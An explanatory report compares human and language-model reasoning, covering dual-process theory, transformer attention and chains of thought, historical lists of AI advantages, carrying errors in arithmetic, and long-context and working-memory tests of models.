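# Cognitive advantages AI systems might have over humans: working memory, speed, error rate and deliberate reasoning

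## Deliberate thought in people and in language models

Deliberate reasoning is thinking on purpose and in steps, as when a person multiplies 47 by 86 without paper. People reason this way slowly, one step at a time, and often make mistakes. They also have a small working memory, which is the set of items a mind can keep active and operate on at one moment. An AI system runs on different machinery, so it may escape some of these limits and share others. Finding out which ones requires examining where each limit comes from.

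To multiply 47 by 86, most people would work out 47 times 80 and 47 times 6, then add the two products. For the first, a person recalls that 8 times 40 is 320 and 8 times 7 is 56, adds them to get 376, and puts back the zero left off the 80 to get 3,760. For the second, they recall that 6 times 40 is 240 and 6 times 7 is 42, and add them to get 282. The total is 4,042, so the person produces seven intermediate results before reaching the answer.

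Memory becomes a problem at the second product. While working out 6 times 47, the person must hold on to 3,760, which plays no part in that product, along with the 47, the 6 and the 240, and must remember that an addition is still to come. Experiments on mental arithmetic are consistent with this, since people do better with a written record of the problem, which spares them from storing it. The calculation also takes time because people do the steps one after another. The final addition requires both products. The products don't depend on each other, so a differently built mind could work them out at the same time, but people take them in turn.

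A mistake can happen at any step. Recalling 7 times 8 as 54 gives 4,022, forgetting the zero gives 658, and dropping a carry in the last addition gives 3,942. The 658 is easy to catch because the answer has to be near 4,000, but the other two look reasonable.

### Two systems, and the case against them

Recalling 8 times 7 feels different from working out 47 times 86, and psychologists commonly assign the two activities to different systems. In *The Characters of the Story*, the first chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman (2011) describes System 1 as running automatically and quickly, with little or no effort and no sense of voluntary control. System 2 directs attention to the mental work that demands it, including complex calculation. He gives the example of 17 times 24, and remarks that an observer would see the person's pupils dilate during the work and shrink again once the person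 found 408 or gave up.

Kahneman took the labels "System 1" and "System 2" from Keith Stanovich and Richard West, and they have stuck even though Stanovich has since dropped them. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) use "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing instead, because "System 1" suggests a single thing in a single place. The label covers many separate processes, from emotional reactions to associations practised until they become automatic, such as times tables.

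In two-system theories, System 1 is supposed to be fast, parallel, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, while System 2 is supposed to be slow, serial, conscious, rule-based and correct. *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (Keren and Schul, 2009) questioned both the coherence of such theories and the evidence for them, in large part because these features do not reliably occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) noted that six either-or features allow 2^6 = 64 combinations, but a strict two-system theory allows only two. A practised driver, for example, can brake on purpose but without effort, a combination that such a theory excludes.

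Melnikoff and Bargh went further in 2018. They argued that nobody had shown that four features (consciousness, efficiency, intention and control) correlate, and concluded that psychologists should abandon the typology.

Evans and Stanovich concede much of this, but reply that most of the listed features only typically accompany each kind of thinking. They define Type 2 processing by its heavy load on working memory and by cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition separate from what one actually believes, which hypothetical thinking requires. Type 2 processing is then slow and step-by-step mostly because it depends on working memory, which has limited capacity.

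They also have evidence that working memory matters in the way they claim. When experimenters hurry people through a logic problem, or make them hold something else in mind while solving it, they give fewer correct answers. Their wrong answers lean towards conclusions they already find believable, whereas one would expect more guessing if the extra burden merely made the problem harder. This suggests that a default response takes over when people lack the time or working memory to deliberate.

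In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) argued that a dual-process theory needs only one dichotomy and does not require features to align. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) replied in *The Insidious Number Two* that a defining feature correlated with nothing else cannot generate any predictions, and they quoted the same theorists still writing as if the features clustered. Their objection is fair against the broadest form of Pennycook and colleagues' claim, but weaker against the 2013 paper, which predicts correlations and gives conditions under which they should vanish.

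A more awkward objection is that working memory may not be what distinguishes deliberate thought. Conway-Smith and West (2022), in *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, start from a design that summarises decades of computer models of the human mind. In that design, nearly every mental action is an if-then rule that fires when its condition appears in working memory, so fast, automatic thought needs working memory too. They conclude that the two systems are regions of a spectrum. Their argument rests on a model rather than an experiment, but even if they are right, the distinction remains useful, because recalling 56 and computing 4,042 place very different loads on working memory. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, also criticises treating intuition and deliberation as mutually exclusive. Multiplication partly supports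 his view, since 8 times 7 is hard work for a young child but plain recall for an adult, and the adult's deliberate multiplication consists largely of such recalls.

With those corrections, the distinction is usable. System 1 is fast, automatic, effortless processing that makes little use of working memory, and System 2, or deliberate reasoning, is slow, effortful, step-by-step processing that depends on it. The critics' point still matters for machines, though, because features that occur together in people may not occur together in a system built differently. For example, a machine could reason step by step quickly and rely on a large working memory.

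### How a language model produces text

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Software first splits the input into tokens, units of text that are often parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model transforms these lists to estimate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. It repeats this many times to produce a long answer.

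A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it transforms its input. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values. In the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Whatever the model retains about arithmetic or French grammar is stored in the weights, which do not change in ordinary use.

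The usual design is the transformer. As Knowles, Witbrock and colleagues (2023), in *A Proposal for a Language Model Based Cognitive Architecture*, describe it, a transformer is a stack of many layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each token's numbers separately. Attention moves information between tokens, and it does so in three moves:

1. From each token's numbers the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further lists of numbers.
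2. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, which gives each one a score s, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of token j is exp(s_j) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens compared.
3. It adds up the values in proportion to those shares and passes the blend on.

In this way, a model processing the equals sign in "47 × 86 =" can use both numbers at once. If the 47 receives a large share of the attention, it contributes a lot. Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel.

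The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the user's question, any supplied documents, the earlier conversation and the model's output so far. Text that drops out of the window no longer affects the next token unless a program puts it back.

In the standard design, every token passes through the same stack of layers, whether it is a comma or the first digit of a hard product. A model that answers 47 times 86 straight away therefore has only a fixed amount of computation available before it produces the first digit of 4,042. A chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, loosens this restriction. The model writes that 47 times 80 is 3,760, then that 47 times 6 is 282, then the total. Each extra token adds another pass through the layers, and each written result stays in the context window,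 where the model can use it, much as a person can look back at a figure on paper.

Early users got chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. A reasoning model is trained to write long ones without being asked, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of chain that ended in a right answer more probable.

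A tool call hands part of the work to another program. The model writes text in an agreed format that names the program and its input, such as a calculator and "47*86". The surrounding software runs the calculator and inserts the result, 4042, into the context window, and the model continues from there. The model has to produce the right request and use the result, but its weights don't do the multiplication.

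### Where the comparison fits

Knowles and colleagues compare a language model's output to a thought that pops into a person's mind, and they place such models closer to System 1. This is a good description of a model that answers immediately. A single pass through the layers starts whenever input arrives, follows a fixed sequence, and stores no intermediate results as text that the model could later inspect or revise.

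Knowles and colleagues held that chain-of-thought prompting did little to give language models deliberate thought, because a model still could not weigh up strategies or go back on a token it had already produced. That was a reasonable view in 2023, but it is now dated. Reasoning models produce chains that try one approach, drop it and start on another. They still cannot ordinarily erase a token, but they can write a correction after it. Knowles and colleagues wanted to supply slow thinking by surrounding language models with a working memory of five separate buffers, where thoughts would accumulate over many rounds. A chain of thought does a rougher version of this in a single running text.

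Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, instead matches neural networks, including language models, to System 1 because of how they draw inferences. She matches System 2 to symbolic systems, which are programs that apply explicit rules to explicit symbols. It seems to follow that a chain of thought is only a long series of System 1 steps, and that only something like the calculator brings in System 2. The disagreement is about whether "System 2" names a kind of mechanism or a way of organising steps. Evans and Stanovich's definition favours the second reading, since it concerns reliance on working memory and doesn't specify what carries out each step. The title of the forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* expresses the same reading, and the multiplication fits it well because it links recalled facts with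 the help of a memory store. By that standard, a written chain of thought arguably counts as deliberate reasoning.

The claim is weaker for cognitive decoupling. A chain of thought can open with "suppose the answer ends in 3" and discard the supposition two lines later, so the text separates supposition from assertion. It is much harder to tell from the text whether anything inside the model also separates them.

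The comparison also fails for working memory, effort and practice. Human working memory holds a handful of items, while the context windows of current models can hold whole books, although models don't necessarily use all of that text well. Mental effort, which dilates people's pupils, has no obvious counterpart in a model. A longer chain of reasoning takes more computation, which grows with the number of tokens. The nearest human analogue is probably Conway-Smith and West's suggestion that effort amounts to the number of cycles the mind runs through. A person who multiplies every day gets quicker, as steps that once took deliberation become automatic. A model with fixed weights can draw on earlier examples while they remain in its window, but after that it retains nothing from them unless somebody trains it again.

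So we learn little about an AI system by labelling it "System 2", and three narrower questions are more useful. The first is which human limits have a counterpart in the AI system on comparable tasks. A model that has written down 3,760 will not forget it the way a person does, but it might still copy the number wrongly or attend to the wrong one. Memory, speed and error need to be compared separately.

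The second question is when a tool such as a calculator counts as part of its user's reasoning. A person with a calculator is still using a separate tool, reading the display and typing in the next figure. An AI system can write new programs and call them in the middle of a chain of thought, and at some point it may make sense to count a program's use and results as part of the system's own reasoning. The system's abilities differ greatly depending on where that point lies.

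The third is about architecture, the fixed design of a mind or model as distinct from its size, its data and what it has learned. People can't redesign the architecture they evolved with, but engineers have repeatedly changed the architecture of models. How far better designs could take an AI system beyond human reasoning depends on whether each improvement yields less than the one before.

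## Finding the cause of a human limit

Long before language models existed, people claimed that machines would escape human limits. Most of these claims appear in three lists, from 2002, 2012 and 2014. All three describe minds that nobody had built, and all three include caveats that later retellings often omit.

### Three lists of advantages

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, noted that ordinary computer programs repeat a task without boredom, run long sequences of simple steps much faster than people can, and don't lose their place through distraction or an overfull short-term memory. But he warned that these advantages "will not necessarily carry over to real AI". A real AI, he wrote, is no more a computer program than a human is a cell, so the whole need not share the properties of its parts. For example, a language model need not add as reliably as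 the chip it runs on.

Yudkowsky's other list covers advantages that he says minds in general "probably" have. Several of these depend on how evolution works. Evolution has no foresight, so it almost never makes two changes that help together but do harm separately. The genetic code, for instance, uses 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution can't give the spare words new meanings, because that would wreck nearly everything already built on the old ones. A human designer can plan both changes at once. Yudkowsky also lists advantages that people have, including an enormous store of evolved complexity and a long record of working. He leaves open whether any particular approach to AI would gain a given advantage, or gain it within fifty years.

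*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorts the claimed advantages into four categories: hardware, self-improvement (including better algorithms and freedom from procrastination), cooperation (including copying a mind and sharing skills between copies), and human handicaps, which are mostly biases. Sotala comes closest to asking why a limit exists when he discusses these handicaps. He points out that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that limited computation causes at least some faulty reasoning. He traces other errors to social life, since evolution may have favoured beliefs that win allies rather than true ones.

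His main caveat is that minds may be hard to change. Faster thinking requires better hardware and copying requires enough of it, but nearly all the other advantages require minds that are easy to understand and modify. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving it would be slow. The evidence from language models is mixed so far. Engineers can copy a model exactly and change its behaviour by training it further, but its abilities are spread over billions of weights, and it has no line of code for carrying digits that they could correct.

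Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Five concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of signals between them, their number, storage capacity, and a mixed group that includes reliability and lifespan. The five software advantages are ease of editing, ease of copying, shared goals, shared memories, and new modules and algorithms. Much of this overlaps with Sotala, but Bostrom says more about the physics, such as how slow nerve signals limit the size at which a brain can still work as a single unit. He also conceded that the brain's computing power still compared well with that of computers, and that minds could swap memories only if they stored them in a common format.

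*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a recent book on AI risk, still uses the hardware argument, but notes that the comparison of neurons with transistors concerns what is possible in principle. That is a much weaker claim than saying that an existing system thinks thousands of times faster than a person.

Larger arguments depend on these lists. The philosopher John Danaher examined Sotala's paper in a post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and used the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that future AI would have decisive advantages over people. The argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, requires this thesis. So does the argument that an AI with hostile goals would cause disaster, since a hostile but weak machine would be no worse than a hostile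 person.

Danaher thought Sotala had made a reasonably strong case for the thesis, but that neither larger conclusion followed without more work, because the advantages also have to be of the right kind. For instance, a machine that never got bored might still be poor at designing machines. Danaher also doubted that copies of an AI would cooperate perfectly, because some self-interest might be useful to any intelligent machine. He set aside the category of human biases, although it is the most relevant to deliberate reasoning.

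### Five possible causes

None of these lists includes a way to check whether a particular machine has a given advantage. The test below is new to this report. The first step is to state the limit as something people do on a specific task, such as dropping a carry in a long sum, because "people have bad memories" is too broad to check. The second step is to look for the cause.

| Cause | Example | What happens in a machine |
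|---|---|---|
| Biological hardware | Reasoning gets worse after hours without rest | The cause disappears |
| Evolved design | Repetitive work becomes boring | The cause disappears, unless designers put it back |
| Cost of the computation | Nobody can search every continuation of a chess game | The cause remains, but more computing power pushes the limit back |
| Missing information | Nobody knows what a rival will invent next year | The cause remains until the machine can get the information |
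| Training on human output | A common misconception fills the training text | The limit can reappear without its original cause |

The first four are causes of limits in people, while the last is a reason a machine could end up with a human limit anyway. A language model learns from human writing, including errors that began in brains quite unlike it. Sotala suggested that an artificial intelligence "might never have the biases in the first place". That is plausible for a mind that engineers design from first principles, but much less so for one that learns by predicting human text.

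Of the possible causes of a human limit, only biological hardware and evolved design are clearly absent from AI systems. Even when one of these is the cause, an AI system may have a different limit that produces the same mistakes. A human limit carries over if the system is held back in a comparable way on comparable tasks, whatever the reason. Finding the human cause therefore helps predict whether an AI system will share the limit, but researchers still have to test the system.

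Researchers can find the cause of a human limit by changing one condition at a time and seeing whether people improve. Rest should help if the cause is tired biological hardware, a written record if it is limited working memory, extra time if it is too little computation, and extra facts if it is missing information. These experiments won't always separate hardware from evolved design, since a small working memory could come from either, but we would expect the same of a machine in both cases.

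Many limits have several causes. Sotala writes that when people are asked how much a company will have grown in five years, they tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. A machine without this habit might still forecast badly, because nobody has the relevant facts yet.

It is harder to tell whether a limit is a design fault or a sensible way to save computation. For example, people overestimate the chance of rare disasters such as shark attacks. Tom Griffiths, who works in psychology and computer science at Princeton, disagrees that this is the fault it appears to be. In *Humans*, a talk published by Edge, he treats people as making decisions by imagining a few possible outcomes.

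Suppose a pleasant swim has a value of 1 and a probability of 0.999, while a shark attack has a value of −5,000 and a probability of 0.001. The expected value of swimming is 0.999 − 5, or about −4, so staying on the beach is better. A swimmer who imagines ten outcomes, each as often as it occurs, has a 0.999^10 = 99% chance of never thinking of the shark. Imagining each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its value gives the steadiest estimate from few samples. The attack then makes up about five in every six imagined outcomes. A swimmer who does this overestimates the danger but usually makes the right choice after imagining one or two outcomes.

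If Griffiths is right, removing this bias from a machine helps only if the machine can draw many more samples. The same may be true of some of the handicaps that Sotala hoped digital minds would edit out.

### What the limits produced

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that human strengths grew out of three limits. People have little time to learn, they have only the fixed amount of computation in a single brain, and they can't copy what is in one brain into another.

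To survive, people had to learn to recognise dangers such as tigers from few examples. They therefore need good inductive biases, which are assumptions that steer a learner towards some conclusions before it has much data. Machines have needed these biases less because they can learn from far more data. Griffiths calculates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on as much text as a person would produce by talking nonstop for over 5,000 years.

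Limited computation leads people to break problems into parts. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but a table of those solutions would be gigantic. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. Their methods fit in a short booklet and use intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first. According to Griffiths, limited communication gave people a need for language and teaching.

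He makes the point about computation precise. An ideal agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility. A limited agent must also decide how to think, so it picks the computation c that maximises

max_a E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c)

where u(x) is the utility of outcome x and E_c is the expectation under the probabilities that the computation yields. When computation is expensive, a rough plan with a few subgoals can beat a thorough search. When it costs nothing, an agent can plan all the way to the end and has no use for subgoals.

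Removing a limit may also remove the strength that the limit produced. This applies mainly while a mind is developing. An adult who gets a calculator can still plan, but a system that never had to work within limits may never learn to plan.

Language models don't fit neatly with Griffiths's expectation that systems without the human limits would lack some human traits. They learned language, and the habit of splitting a problem into parts, from text written by people who had those limits. They also have limited computation per token, and they benefit from intermediate steps, as his reasoning would predict.

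His argument looks stronger for learning from few examples, because the models need so much text. But Griffiths himself suggests thinking of evolution as a kind of training that people receive before birth, so whether people learn from less data depends partly on whether evolution counts as training data.

A task can also impose human limits on an AI system. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe that has to act on its own with little power and a slow link to Earth. The probe faces much the same limits as a person and may need similar skills.

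### Choosing the human baseline

An AI system could be compared with a person without tools, a person with paper, a person with a computer, or a team. Hardly anyone can add two fifty-digit numbers mentally, but a patient adult can do it on paper, and anyone with a computer can do it immediately. An AI system that gets half of these sums right is therefore more accurate than almost everyone without tools, but less accurate than almost everyone with a computer.

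Working in a team removes some individual limits but not others. Two people can add the same numbers separately and compare their answers, which catches many slips. Sotala observes that organisations can do more things at once by adding people, but cannot speed up a single line of thought. Peer review reduces some biases, but working in a group introduces others, such as groupthink. A team is therefore a harder baseline to beat on errors than on speed.

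The right baseline for comparing a person and a model depends on the question. To find out how the two kinds of mind differ, it makes sense to give them equivalent aids. An employer who wants to know which will do a job better should let both use whatever they would normally have. It is easy to give one side an advantage without noticing. For example, a model that writes a chain of thought has something like a sheet of paper, so testing it against a person who isn't allowed to write may be unfair.

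Matching the amount of effort is harder still, partly because the size of the gap between human and computer depends on what one counts. Griffiths said in his talk that Kasparov and the chess computer Deep Blue played under "entirely different conditions", because the computer used far more energy and Kasparov could consider perhaps three moves a second. In the discussion, Neil Gershenfeld objected that this figure is misleading, because a human player updates a great many features of the position at every step, so three moves a second involves far more than three operations.

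At a minimum, researchers should say which humans they tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any important differences between the human test and the AI's. Researchers comparing humans and AI systems on arithmetic or planning could report the same things.

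### A forgotten carry

Adding 38 and 26 requires a carry, because 8 and 6 make 14. A person who forgets the carry answers 54 instead of 64. People take longer and make more errors on sums with a carry, according to earlier experiments summarised in *Categorical and continuous*, a study of the carry effect in the brain.

The person can see both numbers, so missing information can't be the cause. Working memory is the obvious candidate. Someone adding a long list of numbers has to rehearse running totals silently, and *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* cites experiments in which having to rehearse something else interfered with people's arithmetic when it involved counting.

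An error that seems to come from limited working memory may have another cause, so that explanation needs checking. In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, 300 people did a serial addition whose correct total was 4,100. Seventy got it right, and 184 gave the same wrong answer, 5,000. Success did not correlate significantly with any of four measures of memory span. A small memory span therefore doesn't explain who went wrong, though the task might still strain everybody's memory about equally. Some people also drop carries because they have learned a wrong rule. *The effect of a Schema-based method on correcting persistent errors* cites a standard classification that separates false rules from slips. A repeat test helps to tell them apart, because a person with a false rule will keep making the same error.

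For most adults, then, a forgotten carry is probably a slip due in large part to working memory, and so to biology or evolved design. The computation that addition requires also plays a part. 45,555 + 54,444 is 99,999, but 45,555 + 54,445 is 100,000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. Any mind or machine has to handle this dependence, but doing so takes so little computation that a pocket calculator can do it.

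Language models forget carries, although this evidence suggests that a machine would not. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and to write only the answer. All six became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. In many of the errors, the model carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. For most of the models, these errors looked largely like independent accidents, which suggests slips more than a false rule.

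The cause seems to differ from the human one, because the digits stay in the context window and the model doesn't have to rehearse them. But the model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the columns that produce it. Training on human output probably contributes, since people write the highest place value first. If so, the model makes its own errors because it inherited the human way of writing numbers.

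The models also often misaligned the two numbers. People do this on paper too, when they write the columns out of line, but in some of the models the error seems to depend partly on how the numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its software splits long numbers into three-digit tokens, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end.

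These models date from 2024 and 2025. The prompt asked for only the answer, which discourages models from showing their working, but Bie and colleagues found no other prompt that did significantly better. *Close enough?* (2026) tested newer models, small versions of Qwen3.5, on multiplication and found that accuracy generally fell as the amount of carrying rose. Much larger models may do better.

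So a model that answers directly also makes errors when it has to carry digits, even though the human cause is absent. Most of the six models made some mistakes with twenty-digit numbers. That is still far better than most people could do mentally, but a careful person with paper could well be more accurate. Bie and colleagues also tested one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the ability to run code. It then made few errors, and they came from not running the code or from copying its result wrongly, as can happen to a person with a calculator.

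## Comparing working memory

Language models make carrying errors in arithmetic even though every digit stays in their context window. So having a lot of information available doesn't guarantee using it well. Tests of human working memory depend on both storage and use, but some depend much more on one than the other.

### What people can hold in mind

In the simplest experiments, people hear a list and repeat it back. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reported that people can repeat about nine binary digits, eight decimal digits or five one-syllable words. If memory held a fixed amount of information, people would remember fewer than five words, because a word drawn from a set of 1,000 carries about 10 bits and a decimal digit only 3.3. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of chunks, which are groups of elements that it treats as one item.

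Practice can make the chunks bigger. An experimenter named Sidney Smith trained himself to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5. He could remember 12 of these names, which gave him 36 binary digits, and with longer groups he reached about 40.

Miller's seven was a rough figure, and later work lowered it. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, gathered experiments that stopped people from grouping items or silently rehearsing them, for example by making them repeat a single word throughout. People in these experiments held three to five chunks, about four on average. In a later experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who couldn't rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words.

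Capacity also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites estimates of four or five items for colours but only one or two for shaded cubes. Some psychologists doubt that there is a fixed capacity, and explain the same results by how long items last in memory or how much they interfere with each other.

The n-back task requires people to keep updating what they hold in memory. They see a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In the 2-back version, the second T in "T, K, T" is a match. People do much worse as n grows, and many find even n = 3 difficult. Cowan excluded the task from his estimates because people have to revise the list constantly, which may use up some of the capacity they need to hold it. An n-back limit of three is therefore compatible with a capacity of four chunks.

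The psychologist Gary Klein studied experts who make decisions by imagining how a situation will unfold. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) reports his finding that these mental simulations tend to include about three causal factors and six transitions from one state to the next. For example, a professor forecast how Poland would move from socialism to a market economy by thinking about inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. His forecast was fairly accurate, though unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government closed fewer unproductive plants. Less sophisticated experts named only two factors and did not simulate how events would unfold. Klein suspected that working memory limits the size of these simulations.

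### Could a machine hold more?

Bostrom argues, in a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, that better hardware will make larger working memories possible, and that a mind with one might immediately grasp relationships that people have to work through laboriously. Sotala applies this idea to Klein's simulations. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, so an AI might simulate an economy with far more than three factors. It could also write the model down and correct it after a failed forecast, for instance by adding the government's caution as a new factor. Sotala suspects that even a few extra factors would help, partly because superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, probably don't consider vastly more factors than other forecasters do.

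Computer memory isn't the same as working memory, and Bostrom himself calls a direct comparison misleading. Sotala points out that if a computer simulated a human brain, giving the computer more memory would not give the simulated person more working memory. He cites a hypothesis from Unsworth and Engle (2007) that people differ in working memory partly because some are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information. If that is right, more memory could make working memory worse, since there would be more irrelevant information to reject.

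People can also already use paper to store as much extra information as they like, but a computer has the advantage of reading and rewriting its store much faster than a person can use a notebook. The items in human working memory also affect what a person thinks next, whereas a figure in a notebook has no effect until somebody reads it. *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory* (Reser, 2022) proposes a design in which the items active at one moment jointly determine what the system retrieves from long-term memory next.

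Another objection concerns the amount of work a larger working memory requires. If working memory is useful because the mind compares the items in it with one another, the work grows faster than the number of items. How much faster depends on the kind of comparison.

| What the mind checks | 5 items | 9 items | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item against every item, itself included | 25 | 81 | about 3 times |
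| Every possible subset | 32 | 512 | 16 times |
| Every possible ordering | 120 | 362,880 | 3,024 times |

The order of items matters if the mind tries to fit them into a rule with several slots, such as "A lent B to C". A brain that tried every arrangement would need about 3,000 times as much computation for nine items as for five. That could explain why human working memory is so small, although there is no direct evidence here that brains work this way. If they do, the human limit comes from the amount of computation required, and a machine that used the same method would face it too.

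### What attention costs

Language models use the least computationally demanding of these operations, comparing pairs. Suppose a hospital record gives a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and a nurse asks the model for the latest reading. The model has already stored a key and a value for each token in the record. At the end of the question, it compares a query with every stored key, and by the later layers this query can reflect that the nurse wants the latest blood pressure. All three readings score fairly well because they are blood pressures. The 125 should score highest if the model has also encoded the order of the readings.

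The model compares each token with itself and every token before it, so a text of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. For 100,000 tokens, that is about 5 billion. If a large model has 80 layers with 64 sets of these comparisons in each, and each comparison takes 256 multiplications and additions, the total is about 6.6 × 10^15 operations. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would finish in about seven seconds, and blending the values would take about as long again. Doubling the length of the text quadruples this work, which is still feasible.

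Checking every ordering of just 25 items would take the same chip nearly 500 years at one ordering per operation, because there are about 1.6 × 10^25 of them. Attention avoids this computation by comparing items in pairs. When an answer depends on many items at once, the model has to build it up from these comparisons, over several layers or in a written chain of thought. The objection about computation therefore doesn't rule out a huge context window, but it gives a reason to doubt that the model can combine everything in the window.

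Long contexts could also make information harder to find. The shares of attention add up to 1, so every extra token takes some away from the others. If the right token scores 10 points higher than each of the others, its share is e^10/(e^10 + n − 1), where n is the number of tokens the model compares. That is 96% for 1,000 tokens but only 18% for 100,000. A model can compensate by learning to produce bigger differences in score, but this is harder when many of the other tokens resemble the right one.

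### Finding one item

Finding one item in a long text, tracking many items that change, and combining items in reasoning are different abilities, and a model can be very good at one and poor at another. Researchers often treat tests of long contexts as if they all measured the same thing.

Early tests mostly measured how well models could find information in a long context. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models used information better when it was near the start or end of the context than when it was in the middle. In another common test, the model has to answer a question about a sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long unrelated text. This is easy if the question and the needle share words, because the model can look for a match.

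*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the words that the question shared with the needle. For example, the needle might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The paper tested 12 models whose makers claimed context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten of the models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

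Small open models still do badly on this test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. On a question-answering task, the same model fell only from 85.2% to 75.4% over the same range, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. A new method of adjusting how models encode positions raised the larger Qwen2.5-7B from 17.2% to 29.1% on NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, a big improvement to a low score. The best models of 2026 are far more capable than either of these and may well do much better on this test.

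A model's performance also depends on what else is in its context. *UNREAL* (2026) always gave the model the passage that contained the answer, along with either random passages or passages found by searching for the question. The search results lowered its NoLiMa score more than the same number of random passages did, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew. *Context Rot* (2025), by the software company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks such as copying a row of repeated words.

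These results matter for how well AI systems work, but they don't show that people have better working memory. Nobody can read a 32,000-token text once and keep all of it in working memory. A fair comparison would let the person look back at the text, as the model effectively does.

### Tracking many items that change

Tracking is closer to what the n-back task measures. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat". Each category received between 3 and 400 values, shuffled among updates to the others. The model then had to give the last value for every category. This requires little searching, because the right answer is always the most recent value. The task is hard because the old values interfere with recalling the latest one, which psychologists call proactive interference.

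Accuracy was roughly a − b log u, where u is the number of updates per category, so each doubling of u lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Larger models had a smaller b, so their accuracy fell more slowly. The size of the context window made no significant difference once Wang and Sun took model size into account. Most early mistakes were old values of the right category, but under heavy interference models also gave values that had never appeared.

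More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the text length fixed. All 46 categories still changed, but the model was asked to track only some of them. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right when tracking two categories and less than 5% when tracking all 46. This is good evidence that the number of things to track matters separately from text length, though 46 answers also require a longer reply.

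Telling the models to forget the old values hardly helped. It even caused errors to cluster around the instruction, as models tended to pick the values just before it. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user had already asked for the current values and the assistant had answered. This made the earlier updates look like a finished task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

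Wang and Sun conclude that models lack a human ability to discard outdated information. In earlier psychology experiments, people's recall of the latest value stopped getting worse after a certain amount of interference, whereas the models' recall kept declining. But the people and the models did different tasks. A person without notes can hold about four chunks in mind, so could not report 46 values. The medium-sized and large models got all 46 right when there were only a few updates. On this evidence, models can hold far more than people when there is little interference, but heavy interference can remove most of that advantage.

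The tests ended in May 2025, so newer models may do better. Reasoning models had little or no advantage in most of the comparisons, but Wang and Sun could test them on no more than about 100 updates because the models' chains of thought used up the available output. A person with paper would cross out each old value, and a model could similarly keep a table and overwrite its entries.

### Why models confuse similar items

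Researchers have also given language models the n-back task itself. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) found a limit of around n = 3, which looked similar to the human limit. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) replied that weaker models were often doing a different task. A model that answers the 1-back question during a 2-back test will score badly, but that score doesn't measure its memory.

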